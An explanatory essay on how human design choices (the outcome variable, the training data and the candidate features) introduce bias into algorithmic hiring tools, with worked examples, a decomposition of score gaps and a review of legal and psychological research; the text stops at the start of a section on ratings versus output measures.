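# Human choices of outcome, training data and candidate features as the source of bias in algorithmic hiring tools

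## How a hiring tool is built and which steps people decide

Algorithmic hiring is the use of software to make, or help people make, decisions about recruiting and assessing workers. Most of the software discussed here takes the facts an employer holds about an applicant and returns a score. A recruiter or a cut-off rule then uses the scores to narrow the pool of applicants. Few people can follow how a score is produced, so critics often call such software a black box and fear that something inside it discriminates. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) locates the danger earlier, in the choices people make while building the tool.

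### Where the tools sit

Hiring is rarely a single decision. *Help Wanted* (Rieke and Bogen, 2018) describes it as a series of small ones, from who learns of a vacancy to who gets an offer, and notes that software seldom makes the final decision to hire someone but often rejects applicants automatically. Online job boards made applying easier in the 1990s, and as applications multiplied, employers bought applicant tracking systems to organise and evaluate them. Vendors have since added predictive scores and rankings to tools for every part of the process.

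*Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, a survey by Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025), sorts hiring tools by stage. At the sourcing stage, software helps to write and deliver job advertisements and ranks candidates against vacancies. At screening, employers narrow the pool with questionnaires, chatbots, recorded video interviews and games that supposedly measure soft skills. Selection covers background checks and the terms of an offer. The survey also includes the evaluation of current employees. This is not strictly part of hiring, but the departures and other job data that employers record at this stage are used to build later hiring tools.

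The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for its report *Recruitment rewired* (2026). These employers tended to use automation early, before a recruiter had any direct contact with the candidate, and mainly for jobs that attract many applicants or for graduate posts where CVs contain little information. The ICO's *Key findings* describe a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 places that gives a personality assessment to everyone who meets the basic requirements. Some employers also used "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and rejected anyone who gave the wrong answer. A kill question is a fixed rule and involves no prediction, so the steps described below do not apply to it.

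Estimates of how common these tools are depend on the question asked. *State of AI in HR 2026* (2026), from SHRM, a US-based association of human resources (HR) professionals, reports a December 2025 survey of more than 1,700 HR professionals. Thirty-nine per cent worked in organisations that had adopted AI in HR, and 27% reported its use in recruiting. Sixty per cent of organisations with at least 5,000 employees used AI in HR, against 33% of those with fewer than 100. SHRM did not weight the answers, so the figures describe its panel better than they describe employers at large. Its definition of AI use also covers interview scheduling as well as matching candidates to jobs, so only some of the 27% will have a model that scores people. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI During the Recruitment Process* (2026) reports a much higher figure from a survey by Resume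 Genius, a company in the résumé business, but that figure counts any use of AI. Only 6% of hiring managers in the same survey said that AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review.

### From past workers to a score

Kleinberg and colleagues start from the fact that a firm cannot know how well an applicant would do the job, because the applicant has not yet done it. But it can look up how similar people turned out after it hired them. Machine learning, the family of methods behind most of these tools, finds patterns in such past cases and applies them to new ones.

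The past cases fit in a spreadsheet where each row is someone the firm once hired. One or more columns record how that person did on the job, and the rest hold facts from their application. Kleinberg and colleagues use the example of police recruitment, simplified here to four imaginary officers.

| Officer | College degree | Earlier job with the public | Left-handed | Arrests in a year | Rapport with the community (out of 10) |
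|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | 24 | 9 |
| B | yes | no | no | 26 | 5 |
| C | no | yes | no | 14 | 8 |
| D | no | no | yes | 16 | 4 |

Building a tool from such a table takes five steps. The first is collecting the data. Someone at the firm or its software vendor decides which workers to include, how many years back to go, and which facts are worth gathering. The resulting rows, called the training data, leave out everyone the department turned away, because a person who never served has no arrests or rapport to record.

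Next, people choose the outcome variable, the recorded quantity that the model will predict, and it has to be specific. A police department may want good officers, but its records don't measure that directly. Some officers make many arrests and others are good at winning a neighbourhood's trust, so the builders have to pick one measure or set the weights that combine several into an index. If they pick arrests, the tool will give high ranks to candidates who are likely to make many arrests, and the department will slowly fill with such officers.

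The same difficulty comes up in any trade. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, contrasts hiring with spam filtering, where people roughly agree on which messages are spam. They agree much less on whether a good employee is the one who sells the most or the one who is never late. According to Rieke and Bogen, employers judge the quality of a hire by performance reviews, output, later promotion or discipline, and very often by how long the person stays, which is easy to count. Chalfin and colleagues (2016), in *Productivity and Selection of Human Capital with Machine Learning*, applied these methods to actual police hiring. The outcomes that Kleinberg and colleagues report from that work were shootings by officers and complaints of verbal or physical abuse, rather than the arrests or rapport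 of the earlier example.

In the third step, people choose the candidate features, which are the columns that the fitting process may use. They can create new columns from old ones, such as body mass index from height and weight. They can also exclude columns because the measurements are poor or the law prohibits their use. A candidate feature may end up with a large weight in the finished model or with none.

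Next, a fitting method calculates the weight of each feature from the data, so no programmer chooses the weights. Suppose the builders have chosen arrests as the outcome to predict. Officers with a degree averaged 25 arrests a year and those without averaged 15. Officers who had previously worked with the public averaged 19, and the others 21. Left-handers and right-handers both averaged 20. Linear regression, one of the oldest fitting methods, turns these differences into a rule that starts at 16, adds 10 for a degree, subtracts 2 for an earlier job with the public, and gives left-handedness no weight.

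The same procedure produces a different rule when run on the rapport column. This rule starts at 4, adds 4 for an earlier job with the public and adds 1 for a degree. The arrests rule gives 26 points to an applicant with a degree but no experience with the public, and 14 to one with the experience but no degree. The rapport rule gives the same two applicants 5 and 8. Their order reverses because someone chose a different column to predict.

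Newcomers tend to run two things together at this point. People set the range of candidate features, while the fitting process picks and weights features within that range. Kleinberg and colleagues find that audiences often ask who will program a police hiring tool, whether that person has ever served in the police or lived in a distressed neighbourhood, and what stops a misguided programmer from choosing the wrong factors. The worry is natural, but it attaches to the one step where the programmer ordinarily does little choosing of that kind. (Programmers do still choose the fitting method and its settings.)

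The range matters a good deal, as the toy table shows. Suppose the department never asked applicants about earlier jobs. The fitting process could then use only the degree and the writing hand, and its best rapport rule would give 7 to anyone with a degree and 6 to anyone without. Our two applicants would swap places again, this time though nobody had changed the outcome or adjusted a weight.

Some people object to judging an applicant by how others with similar records performed. Kleinberg and colleagues reply that every prediction about a person works this way, whether a manager or a machine makes it. If applicants had nothing in common with past workers, an employer could learn nothing about them from past workers. This answers the objection to grouping people at all, but it doesn't settle which groupings an employer ought to use.

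Last, the builders test the rule on held-out records, the rows of past workers they did not use in the fitting. They need this test because a rule can match the data it was fitted to by accident. The arrests rule reproduces all four officers' figures exactly, but it has four adjustable numbers (a starting value and three weights), so it could have matched any four figures in that column. Testing it on a fifth officer would be fairer. Kleinberg and colleagues cite Netflix's prize competition for better film recommendations, in which the company kept the test data secret so that no team could tune its entry to them. Often nobody outside the project guards the test set in that way, and one has to trust the builders not to have looked.

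To test the rule, people choose which records to hold out from training and how much error to accept, and the data determine the rule's score. The test compares the rule's predictions with the same outcome that the builders picked in the second step, so a rule that accurately predicts how many arrests a police officer will make will pass even if arrests are a bad measure of police work.

### Trainer and screener

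"Algorithm" can mean two different things here, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the trainer and the screener. The trainer is the process that turns data and an outcome variable into a scoring rule. The screener is that rule, which the employer applies to new applicants. In the police example, the trainer is the regression and the screener is the short rule that starts at 16. A real screener may have thousands of weights instead of three, but a trainer produces it in the same way.

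Distinguishing the screener from the trainer helps show where to look for an answer. Suppose a rejected applicant asks whether a degree would have changed the result. Anyone with access to the screener can find out by changing that one entry and running the rule again. Explaining why a degree counts for so much requires examining the trainer and the training data, outcome and candidate features that people supplied to it.

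Kleinberg and colleagues state the limits of this picture. It suits decisions that an organisation makes many times, since a trainer needs enough past cases to find a pattern. It also assumes that the training data, the trainer and the screener stay fixed, so that someone can store and inspect them. Online advertising systems break that assumption because they retrain constantly on new data and may keep no snapshot of any given moment, so the picture does not fit some sourcing tools. It also does not fit an employer who asks a general-purpose language model to rank résumés, since that employer chose neither the model's training data nor its outcome variable.

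### Disparity, bias and two legal terms

Writers on hiring tools use "bias" loosely. Rieke and Bogen, for instance, apply it to the prejudices of individual managers, to workplace cultures that reward men for ambition and punish women for it, and to the lasting effects of segregation. Narrower terms make it easier to follow an argument about where bias comes from.

A disparity is any difference between groups in scores or selection rates, whatever its cause. If men average 70 on a screener and women average 60, the disparity is 10 points. Anyone who has the scores and knows the applicants' sex can compute it.

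Bias, in the sense used from here on, is the part of the disparity that the tool's design accounts for. Kleinberg and colleagues, in a mathematical appendix, start from the difference in average job performance that would exist between two groups of applicants if one could measure performance perfectly. Whatever the score gap contains beyond that real difference came in through the design:

disparity in scores = real difference in performance + bias

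If the real difference between the men and women above is 4 points, the bias is 6. If the real difference were 12, the bias would be −2, and the tool would be understating it. An employer can measure the disparity directly, but people have to estimate the bias or argue about it, because no employer has a perfect measure of performance.

The real difference between groups may itself result from injustice. Kleinberg and colleagues call this structural disadvantage, and their examples of its causes include badly funded schools and workplaces so hostile to women that women's output suffers. A tool with no bias in this narrow sense can still pass on the full effect of such injustice.

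Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers distinguish two ways of breaking it. One is disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, with or without ill will. An employer who prefers male managers because company records show that women leave sooner commits disparate treatment, even if the records are accurate.

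Disparate impact concerns practices that are neutral on their face. If a security firm requires recruits to run at a certain speed, and the rule excludes far more women than men, the firm must show a strong connection between that speed and the job. Otherwise the rule is unlawful, whatever the firm intended. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate disparate impact statistically. It measures "unjustified" disparities, such as hiring decisions that favour members of one group over similarly qualified members of another, whether or not anyone considered group membership.

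A screener can have zero statistical bias and still meet a legal definition of discrimination. Suppose the employer with the departing managers builds a screener that accurately predicts length of stay, with sex as one of the candidate features. If length of stay is what makes a good manager at that company, the score gap between men and women equals the real difference and the bias is zero. The screener still gives women lower scores because they are women, and Kleinberg and colleagues class that kind of preference as disparate treatment.

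## The argument that design choices, not model internals, carry the risk

Several years before Kleinberg and colleagues wrote, Solon Barocas, a researcher on machine learning and fairness, and Andrew Selbst, a lawyer and former engineer, traced discrimination to the way people build models. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014) examined how Title VII applies to "data mining", then the common name for finding useful patterns in large sets of records. The *California Law Review* published the essay in 2016, and Kleinberg and colleagues cite it as a starting point.

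### Five routes to discrimination

Barocas and Selbst (2015) also presented their essay's list of what can go wrong to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII. That version, *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, is the easiest to follow and goes through the building of a hiring model step by step.

Bias can start with the choice of how to measure a "good" employee, because some measures disadvantage protected groups more than others.

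The past examples can bias a hiring model in two ways. They may contain earlier prejudice. If an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges, a model trained on those decisions will reject them too. The examples may also include too few people of one kind. If a handful of older workers excel at a job but have different credentials from the many younger workers who also do well, the model will favor the younger workers' credentials and give little weight to those of the older workers.

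Barocas and Selbst call the next problem granularity, or how much detail the records hold about each person. Employers put great weight on the reputation of an applicant's college, which may be a poor indicator of skill. Members of some protected groups graduate from prestigious colleges at lower rates, so a model given only the college will overlook a larger share of their able applicants. More detailed data would help, but it costs money to collect, while applications already include the college's name.

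Even when a model has good data and a sensible outcome variable, its features can act as proxies for traits such as race. Evolv, a company that predicted staff turnover for employers, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors of who would leave. Because American neighbourhoods are segregated by race, that distance can also correlate with race. Evolv dropped the feature, but other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious rule for deciding how strong such a correlation must be before an employer should worry.

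The last source of bias is masking, in which an employer deliberately searches for an innocent-looking feature that tracks race or sex and then uses it to decide whom to hire. Barocas and Selbst think people worry about this too much, because employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer gains little from such an expensive way of hiding it. They expect unintended discrimination to be far more common and easier to miss.

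They also sort these problems by whether the model is "not good enough" or "too good". A model trained on prejudiced ratings is not good enough, because it predicts the wrong thing or predicts badly. A model that uses commuting distance may be too good, because it picks up a real pattern that happens to follow racial lines.

Barocas and Selbst are more pessimistic than Kleinberg and colleagues, who wrote later, about tracing discrimination to its source. They describe the discrimination as an emergent property of the process that no programmer consciously chose, and argue that it can therefore be unusually hard to find its source or explain it to a court. Kleinberg and colleagues also look for the source in how the model is built, but expect it to be easier to find there than in a human decision. They call the people who build algorithms, and the choices those people make about outcomes,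 candidate features and training data, the "Achilles' heel" of algorithms.

Kleinberg and colleagues make this argument more strongly in one version of their paper than in another. In a February 2019 manuscript, they write that "we do not need safeguards against algorithms", only against the biases of the people who built them. In the version the National Bureau of Economic Research circulated that month, they say more cautiously that safeguards against the builders' biases "could play a key role". The cautious wording is easier to defend because it also leaves room for checks on the finished screener.

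### The argument in four steps

Stripped of its legal setting, the argument runs as follows.

1. A trainer optimises only what people give it.
2. Once people have fixed the outcome variable, the training data, the candidate features and the training procedure, the screener follows mechanically.
3. So any bias in the screener came in through one of those choices.
4. A firm can record the choices and outsiders can examine them, which nobody can do with a human recruiter's motives.

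The argument starts from the premise that a trainer has no hidden motive. A manager who dislikes working with women may mark a woman down and rank a weaker man above her. A trainer treats sex as one more column, like left-handedness in the police example, and gives it weight only if it helps to predict the outcome.

Kleinberg and colleagues' own example makes this less reassuring. They imagine a firm whose customers buy more readily from white salespeople. An algorithm trained to predict sales will then favour white applicants precisely because it predicts sales well. Kleinberg and colleagues class the result as disparate treatment, as they would if a manager had followed the customers' tastes.

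Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the screener follows mechanically from human design choices, in response to the fear that a complicated model might do "literally anything". They say the trainer summarises the data it receives, which makes it in some sense the opposite of a black box. They allow for two exceptions, both of which they class under the choice of training procedure. A dishonest builder could hide a line of code that lowers every woman's score, and a careless one could put too little work into the fitting, so that the screener predicts poorly and hurts one group more than another. The claim that the screener follows mechanically is the step most open to objection, because the same records can often yield several equally accurate screeners that rank people differently.

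That classification also affects the inference that "any bias came in through one of those choices". If "training procedure" covers everything that happens between the spreadsheet and the finished score, the conclusion is true almost by definition, because anything that goes wrong during fitting counts as a choice of procedure, whether or not anyone knew they were making one. The argument is useful only if people can identify the choice, change it and see the scores change.

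The conclusion also covers only the screener, not how people use it. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) lists seven sources of harm in machine learning, spanning data collection, development and deployment. A recruiter who ignores high scores for applicants from one group can discriminate even if the screener is flawless. Kleinberg and colleagues briefly mention such overrides and point out that, with proper records, one can at least see where they happened.

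None of the four steps requires prejudiced programmers. Kleinberg and colleagues stress how easily a builder can pick a convenient outcome variable without noticing that it disfavours anyone. Their argument therefore fits with Barocas and Selbst's account of discrimination as an "emergent property", since the builder chooses the variable but doesn't intend its effect.

Kleinberg and colleagues also do not treat every disparity as bias. When they wrote, the poverty rate among black Americans was twice that among white Americans, and the average black household had about a seventh of the average white household's net worth. They would find it remarkable if differences that large did not affect children's later outcomes. If they do, a screener that predicts accurately will give different average scores to different groups.

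Proponents of this argument don't promise that software alone will make hiring fairer. In a later restatement of the position, Sunstein (2020) accepts that algorithms as currently used can increase the risk of discrimination. The hoped-for improvement in detecting discrimination depends on changes to law and regulation.

### Opaque recruiters and inspectable software

The last of the four steps compares two kinds of opacity. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary trial, which they call highly stylised. A real estate company has hired few women. The plaintiff shows that she, like most female applicants, has more schooling than the men who got jobs. The company answers that it cares more about work experience, and the men have more of it. Her lawyers call this an excuse invented afterwards. The managers used no formula; they considered each applicant as a whole and judged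 who would be the "best worker". None of them says anything incriminating on the stand, and it remains hard to know whether the company discriminated.

The managers may be lying, or they may not know. Kleinberg and colleagues draw on psychological research into how badly people explain their own behaviour. In experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, people were less likely to help a stranger when more bystanders were present. The researchers asked the participants, in every way they could think of, whether the others had influenced them, and the participants persistently said no.

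Statistics can reveal a pattern that testimony does not. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who also co-wrote the hiring argument, sent employers in Boston and Chicago fictitious résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more interview calls than those with African-American-sounding names. But such a result cannot establish what happened to one applicant at one firm. Comparing that firm's own hires often fails too, because it may have made only ten hires in five years and have twenty plausible qualifications to compare them on.

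Suppose the real estate company had used a screener. The lawyers ask for the screener, the trainer and the training data. Their experts change the sex on otherwise identical applications and find that the scores stay the same. They also find that the builders had set the screener to predict an employee's first-year sales, and that this choice has a disparate impact on women. When they try sales over the first two years, the disparate impact disappears and total sales hardly change, so the employer would struggle to justify the first-year measure.

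Kleinberg and colleagues regard it as mathematically impossible to tell what a screening algorithm will do by reading its code, so an expert has to run it. They accept that the model's internals are opaque, but argue that a court does not need to understand them because it can examine what went into the model and experiment with what comes out.

The comparison is a little unfair to the humans because it sets a well-regulated screener, with every component on file, against managers who wrote nothing down. An employer could also require interviewers to fill in a fixed scoring sheet, which a court could then read. Software still has a real advantage, because an employer can rerun a screener with the applicants' sexes swapped but cannot rerun interviews that way.

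Motives still matter, though. The file shows that someone chose first-year sales as the outcome, but it may not show why, and the person who chose it can lie or forget like any manager. Kleinberg and colleagues respond that a firm's past records can be used to check its explanation. If a firm says it chose punctual attendance as the outcome because it values attendance most, its past performance reviews and promotions may contradict that. This check is much less useful against a new firm than against one with a long history of reviews.

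All of this assumes that the components still exist and that the firm must hand them over, so Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require record-keeping. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) reach a similar condition in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, using a mathematical model of regulation in which some of the private firms that build algorithms may want to discriminate. In this model, if the firms must disclose their algorithms, discrimination is strictly lower than if humans made all the decisions.

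### Splitting a score gap into parts

Kleinberg and colleagues see the legal problem as working out which part of the process produced a gap between groups. An appendix to their paper expresses this problem mathematically, starting from the relation between disparity, real difference and bias, and then splitting the bias into three parts.

Let x be a description of an applicant that includes every fact that bears on the job, and let f(x) be that applicant's true productivity. Let p(x) be the share of the advantaged group with description x, and q(x) the share of the disadvantaged group. A group's average productivity is the sum, over all x, of f(x) times the group's share at x.

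For any quantity v that depends on x, D(v) is the advantaged group's average minus the disadvantaged group's:

D(v) = Σ [p(x) − q(x)] v(x)

The sum runs over all possible descriptions x. So D(f) is the real gap in productivity.

The builders know neither f nor the whole of x, and have to make do with substitutes:

- g(x) is the outcome variable, such as a manager's rating, which they use in place of true productivity.
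- r(x) is the shortened description, which contains only the candidate features.
- h turns the shortened description into a prediction. The prediction for an applicant is h(r(x)), or h∘r for short. The appendix does not pin h down further, but the natural reading is the best prediction of g that anyone could make from those features with unlimited, representative records.
- t is the builders' estimate of h from the training data they actually have. The finished screener is therefore t∘r.

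The disparity in scores is D(t∘r). To split it, one adds and subtracts the three gaps in between:

D(t∘r) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h∘r) − D(g)] + [D(t∘r) − D(h∘r)]

On the right, D(f), D(g) and D(h∘r) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus. They cancel and leave D(t∘r), so the two sides are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues call D(f) structural disadvantage. They attribute the three brackets, from left to right, to the choice of outcome variable, the choice of candidate features and the training procedure, which includes the choice of training data.

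In a hypothetical example, a firm's applicants come in equal numbers from an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. In the advantaged group, 50% have training for the job, 80% can stay late and 80% live near the office, compared with 40%, 30% and 20% in the disadvantaged group. Only training affects productivity, but managers also give higher ratings to people who stay late.

| Quantity | Rule | Advantaged average | Disadvantaged average | Gap |
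|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, true productivity | 60, plus 20 if trained | 70 | 68 | 2 |
| g, manager's rating | 54, plus 20 if trained, plus 10 if able to stay late | 72 | 65 | 7 |
| h∘r, best prediction of the rating from training and address | 57, plus 20 if trained, plus 5 if living nearby | 71 | 66 | 5 |
| t∘r, the screener | 55, plus 20 if trained, plus 10 if living nearby | 73 | 65 | 8 |

The application form has no question about staying late, so the only candidate features are training and address. Address partly substitutes for the missing answer. Of the applicants who live nearby, 80% can stay late, against 30% of the others, so a nearby address should add an average of 5 points from the managers' 10-point bonus for staying late. But the firm has few past workers to learn from, and those who lived nearby happened to have especially good ratings. The trainer therefore gives a nearby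 address 10 points instead of 5.

Putting the gaps into the formula gives:

8 = 2 + (7 − 2) + (5 − 7) + (8 − 5) = 2 + 5 − 2 + 3

Of the 8 points, 2 are the real difference and 6 are bias. Choosing the manager's rating adds 5 points, and the training procedure adds 3.

The choice of features contributes −2, so it narrowed the gap. Address is an imperfect stand-in for staying late, so the prediction reflects only part of the managers' bonus for staying late. If an engineer added the missing question to the form, the tool would, with enough data, predict the managers' ratings better, and the gap in h∘r would rise from 5 to 7. More information about applicants makes a tool fairer only if the outcome variable is worth predicting.

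### Limits of the arithmetic

The formula holds for any inputs. If an analyst replaced g in it with the applicant's height in centimetres and left the screener unchanged, D(g) would change but still cancel, and the parts would still add up to 8. The formula therefore shows where in the sequence a gap opened but cannot prove what caused it. Proving the cause requires changing a design choice, retraining the model and comparing the results, as the experts did in the imaginary trial.

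A real firm also cannot fill in the whole table. It can calculate its screener's average scores, but it has ratings only for the people it hired, and it never observes f. Its records would look the same whether the 7-point gap in ratings were 2 points of real difference and 5 of bias, or 5 of real difference and 2 of bias.

The split also depends on the order in which one takes the choices. The appendix changes the outcome variable first and the features second. Now take the features first. The best prediction of true productivity from training and address is simply the productivity rule, since address has no effect on productivity and the form already asks about training. The gap stays at 2, so the choice of features contributes nothing. Next, replace productivity with the manager's rating. The gap rises from 2 to 5, so the outcome variable contributes 3 points, where before it contributed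 5:

8 = 2 + 0 + 3 + 3

Both accounts are correct. The managers' preference for people who stay late can affect the score only to the extent that the features reflect it. The choice of outcome and the choice of features therefore produce the effect jointly, and there is no neutral way to divide it between them. If a lawyer told a court that the outcome variable "accounts for five of the eight points", that figure would depend partly on the facts and partly on a convention for dividing the effect.

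Three of the four authors have since used a different division. In *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) write the measured outcome as the outcome of interest plus a measurement error. They then divide the gap in predictions between groups into differences in base rates (the groups' real averages), measurement error and estimation error. There is no separate term for candidate features. Their effects and those of the training procedure are included in estimation error, which is the difference between a group's average prediction and its average measured outcome.

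For the invented firm, this gives 2 + 5 + 1. The 1 combines the features' −2 and the training procedure's 3, so anyone who saw only that figure might conclude that little had gone wrong after the choice of outcome. The three-part version is closer to what an analyst could estimate because it needs no h, but the four-part version is better for finding faults that offset each other.

Both versions concern averages, but applicants care about who is selected. Suppose that training and address are unrelated within each group. The screener scores trained applicants 85 if they live nearby and 75 if they live further away, and untrained applicants 65 and 55 respectively. A cut-off of 70 selects everyone with training, which is 50% of the advantaged group and 40% of the disadvantaged group. Selecting on true productivity would pick the same people, so the 6 points of bias do not affect who is selected.

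If the cut-off moves to 80, only trained people who live nearby get through, which is 40% of the advantaged group and 8% of the disadvantaged group. The average gap in scores is still 8. The measure that Jung and colleagues propose suits this case better because it compares similarly qualified people. Among the trained applicants, who are all equally productive, the screener now selects 80% of the advantaged group and 20% of the disadvantaged group.

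Averages can also hide the granularity problem that Barocas and Selbst described. If the records contain too little information about the disadvantaged group, a screener might score everyone in the group close to the group's average. The errors would cancel out and leave D unchanged, but the group's strongest candidates would miss any high cut-off.

The formula also misses the models Barocas and Selbst call "too good", but for a different reason. When a proxy accurately predicts true productivity, all three brackets can be zero, though a court might still find a disparate impact.

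The weakest assumption, built into f, is that an applicant's productivity is fixed by their description x and doesn't depend on the workplace. Kleinberg and colleagues know that this is doubtful. They cite a study of a French grocery chain by Dylan Glover and co-authors, in which minority workers were less productive when they worked with managers who showed more bias on a psychological test. These managers interacted less with their minority staff, who then put in less effort.

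Suppose hostile colleagues at the invented firm reduce each disadvantaged worker's output by 3 points. The disadvantaged group's average falls to 65, against 70 for the advantaged group. If f means output at this firm as it is, the real gap becomes 5 points and the outcome variable contributes only 2. If f means output under fair treatment, the real gap is again 2 points and the outcome variable contributes 5. The 3 points lost to hostility therefore count as structural disadvantage under the first definition and as bias under the second.

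Here the employer's own workplace caused the harm, whereas "structural disadvantage" suggests causes for which the employer is not to blame, such as bad schools and poor neighbourhoods. Kleinberg and colleagues classify such cases inconsistently. They discuss a hostile workplace as a limit on what prediction can do, but a university with a hostile campus as an example of badly chosen training data. Running the trainer does not help to decide between the definitions, because records from one hostile workplace do not show how the same people would have done in a better one.

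## Choosing the outcome: what counts as a good worker

The outcome a hiring tool is trained to predict is only a proxy for the quality an employer wants. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even a shop cashier can be judged in several ways. A good cashier might be one whose till balances, who arrives on time, whose customers come back, or who sells a lot. A shop could record all four, but these measures would probably rank the same cashiers differently.

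### Label bias and the criterion problem

Researchers in machine learning often call the outcome variable a label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) describes label bias as systematic error in what people record when they cannot observe the outcome they care about. Courts, for example, want to know who will commit another crime, but their records contain arrests, which also depend on how heavily police patrol a neighbourhood.

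Random errors do much less harm. If a clerk occasionally mistypes sales figures, the averages for men and women stay about right, and with enough records the trainer still finds the correct pattern. But if a firm credits every joint sale to the senior partner, and most senior partners are men, the women's figures are too low, and more records won't correct them. From here on, label bias means that the outcome variable mismeasures performance more for one group than for another, which is slightly narrower than Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' definition. In the notation of Kleinberg and colleagues' appendix, it is D(g) − D(f), the gap in the recorded outcome minus the gap in true productivity. At the invented firm, where managers gave extra points for staying late, it was 7 − 2 = 5.

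Psychologists who study hiring faced this problem long before anyone used machine learning to hire. They call a measure of job performance a criterion, because it is the standard by which they judge a selection test. To find out whether a typing test picks good secretaries, they might compare applicants' test scores with the ratings their supervisors give them a year later. If the ratings are a poor measure of performance, they can learn little from the comparison, however well designed the test is. A criterion is deficient if it leaves out part of the job, as a count of a police officer's arrests leaves out rapport with the community. It is contaminated if it picks up something other than the worker's performance, as sales figures can pick up the wealth of a salesperson's district.

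This is the criterion problem, and it has no fully satisfactory solution, because checking a criterion would require a better one. Ford, Kraiger and Schechtman (1986) noted in *Study of Race Effects in Objective Indices and Subjective Evaluations of Performance* that the field accepted the problem as critical but had made few attempts to examine its performance measures systematically.

Machine learning makes the problem worse in one respect, because a screener measures only what the trainer could predict of the criterion. Any fault in the criterion that the candidate features can predict therefore enters the score. A typing test, by contrast, measures typing even if the criterion is bad.

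### Predicting an opinion and predicting a count

Kleinberg and colleagues suspect that disparate impact most often enters by accident when builders use a trainer to predict a human judgment instead of an external measure of the work. A supervisor's rating depends on the supervisor as well as the worker. Suppose the supervisors at some firm take half a point off for a foreign accent. A degree from abroad will then help predict lower ratings, so the trainer will give it a negative weight. Testing on held-out records won't expose this, because the same supervisors rated those workers too, and fitting the ratings more closely will only reproduce the penalty more accurately.

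The number of parcels a driver delivers doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the driver. The count can still be unfair, for instance if a manager gives certain drivers the worst routes. But the firm has a list of the routes, so an analyst can compare drivers on similar ones and correct the count. If a supervisor takes half a point off a driver's rating because of an accent, there is no record of the deduction that an analyst could use to correct the rating.

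The two kinds of outcome overlap. A promotion is a manager's opinion recorded in the payroll, and each sale in a sales total was a customer's decision.

Judgments can also favour the group one would expect them to disadvantage. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research on financial analysts by Clifton Green and co-authors, in which men's earnings forecasts may have been slightly more accurate on average, but women had better overall professional reputations. A bank's screener might therefore favour men if trained on forecast accuracy and women if trained on reputation.

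### The usual outcomes and whom they can hurt

Past hiring decisions are the easiest outcome to use, because every earlier applicant was either hired or rejected, while only those who got the job have a performance record. Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, describes a company that examines hundreds of variables about job seekers, analyses a firm's past hiring, and recommends only the applicants it thinks the firm will want. Such a tool predicts recruiters' decisions, including the effects of their prejudices, and contains no information about how anyone performed in the job.

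Managers' ratings at least concern people who did the job, but they can differ with the manager's race. *A Meta-Analysis of Ratee Race Effects in Performance Ratings* (Kraiger and Ford, 1985) pooled 74 studies in which white people rated 17,159 workers and 14 studies in which Black people rated 2,428. On average, both groups of raters gave higher ratings to workers of their own race. The size of the correlation between race and rating was 0.18 for white raters and 0.22 for Black raters. The effect was more likely in real workplaces where Black workers made up a small share of the staff. These findings don't show which raters were more accurate, but a firm whose supervisors nearly all belong to one group has reason to be wary of its own ratings.

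Customer ratings raise the same worry, and the employer also has not chosen or trained the raters. A firm can ask a manager to justify a low mark and require managers to use a fixed scoring sheet, but it is unlikely to be able to do either with a passenger who gave a driver two stars.

Sales figures can also be a biased measure of performance if customers discriminate. For example, two equally persuasive salespeople, one white and one Black, might each speak to 200 customers and convince 50 of them. If a tenth of those convinced will not buy from a Black salesperson, the white salesperson makes 50 sales and the Black salesperson 45. These figures are accurate, and if performance means revenue, the real difference is 5 sales and there is no label bias. If performance means skill at selling, the real difference is zero and all 5 sales are label bias. Choosing revenue as the measure is still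 legally risky for an employer, because acting on customers' prejudice can count as disparate treatment.

Kleinberg and colleagues use a data-entry firm as their example for hours and attendance. Output there looks easy to measure, since the firm can count what each person enters. The firm might still choose hours at work as its outcome, on the grounds that an unused computer wastes money. Women on average do more childcare than men, so hours may differ even where the quality of the work does not. If men and women both enter 100 records an hour, but men average 40 hours a week and women 35, there is no gap in records per hour, a gap of 5 in weekly hours, and a gap of 500 in weekly records. A dishonest builder could pick the outcome with the widest gap and present it as a neutral business measure.

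Employers care about length of stay because replacing people is expensive. But people leave for many reasons, some of them the employer's fault. A woman who left after six months because she was harassed has the same recorded length of stay as a man who left after six months because he was bored, so a model trained on this data will mark down applicants who resemble either of them. Some mediocre workers also stay a long time because they have no better offer.

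The choice of outcome also determines which proxies are useful. Commuting distance helped Evolv predict who would leave, but it may have nothing to do with how well a person handles a complaint or packs a box. If the builders had used the trainer to predict errors instead of tenure, it might have given distance no weight, even with distance still among the candidate features.

### Are ratings more biased than output figures?

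If prejudiced supervisors caused most of the gap between Black and white workers' ratings, the gap should shrink when researchers switch to objective measures such as units produced or days absent. Several meta-analyses, which pool many studies, have made this comparison. They express gaps in standard deviations, where a gap of 0.2 means that the average white worker scored higher than about 58% of Black workers.

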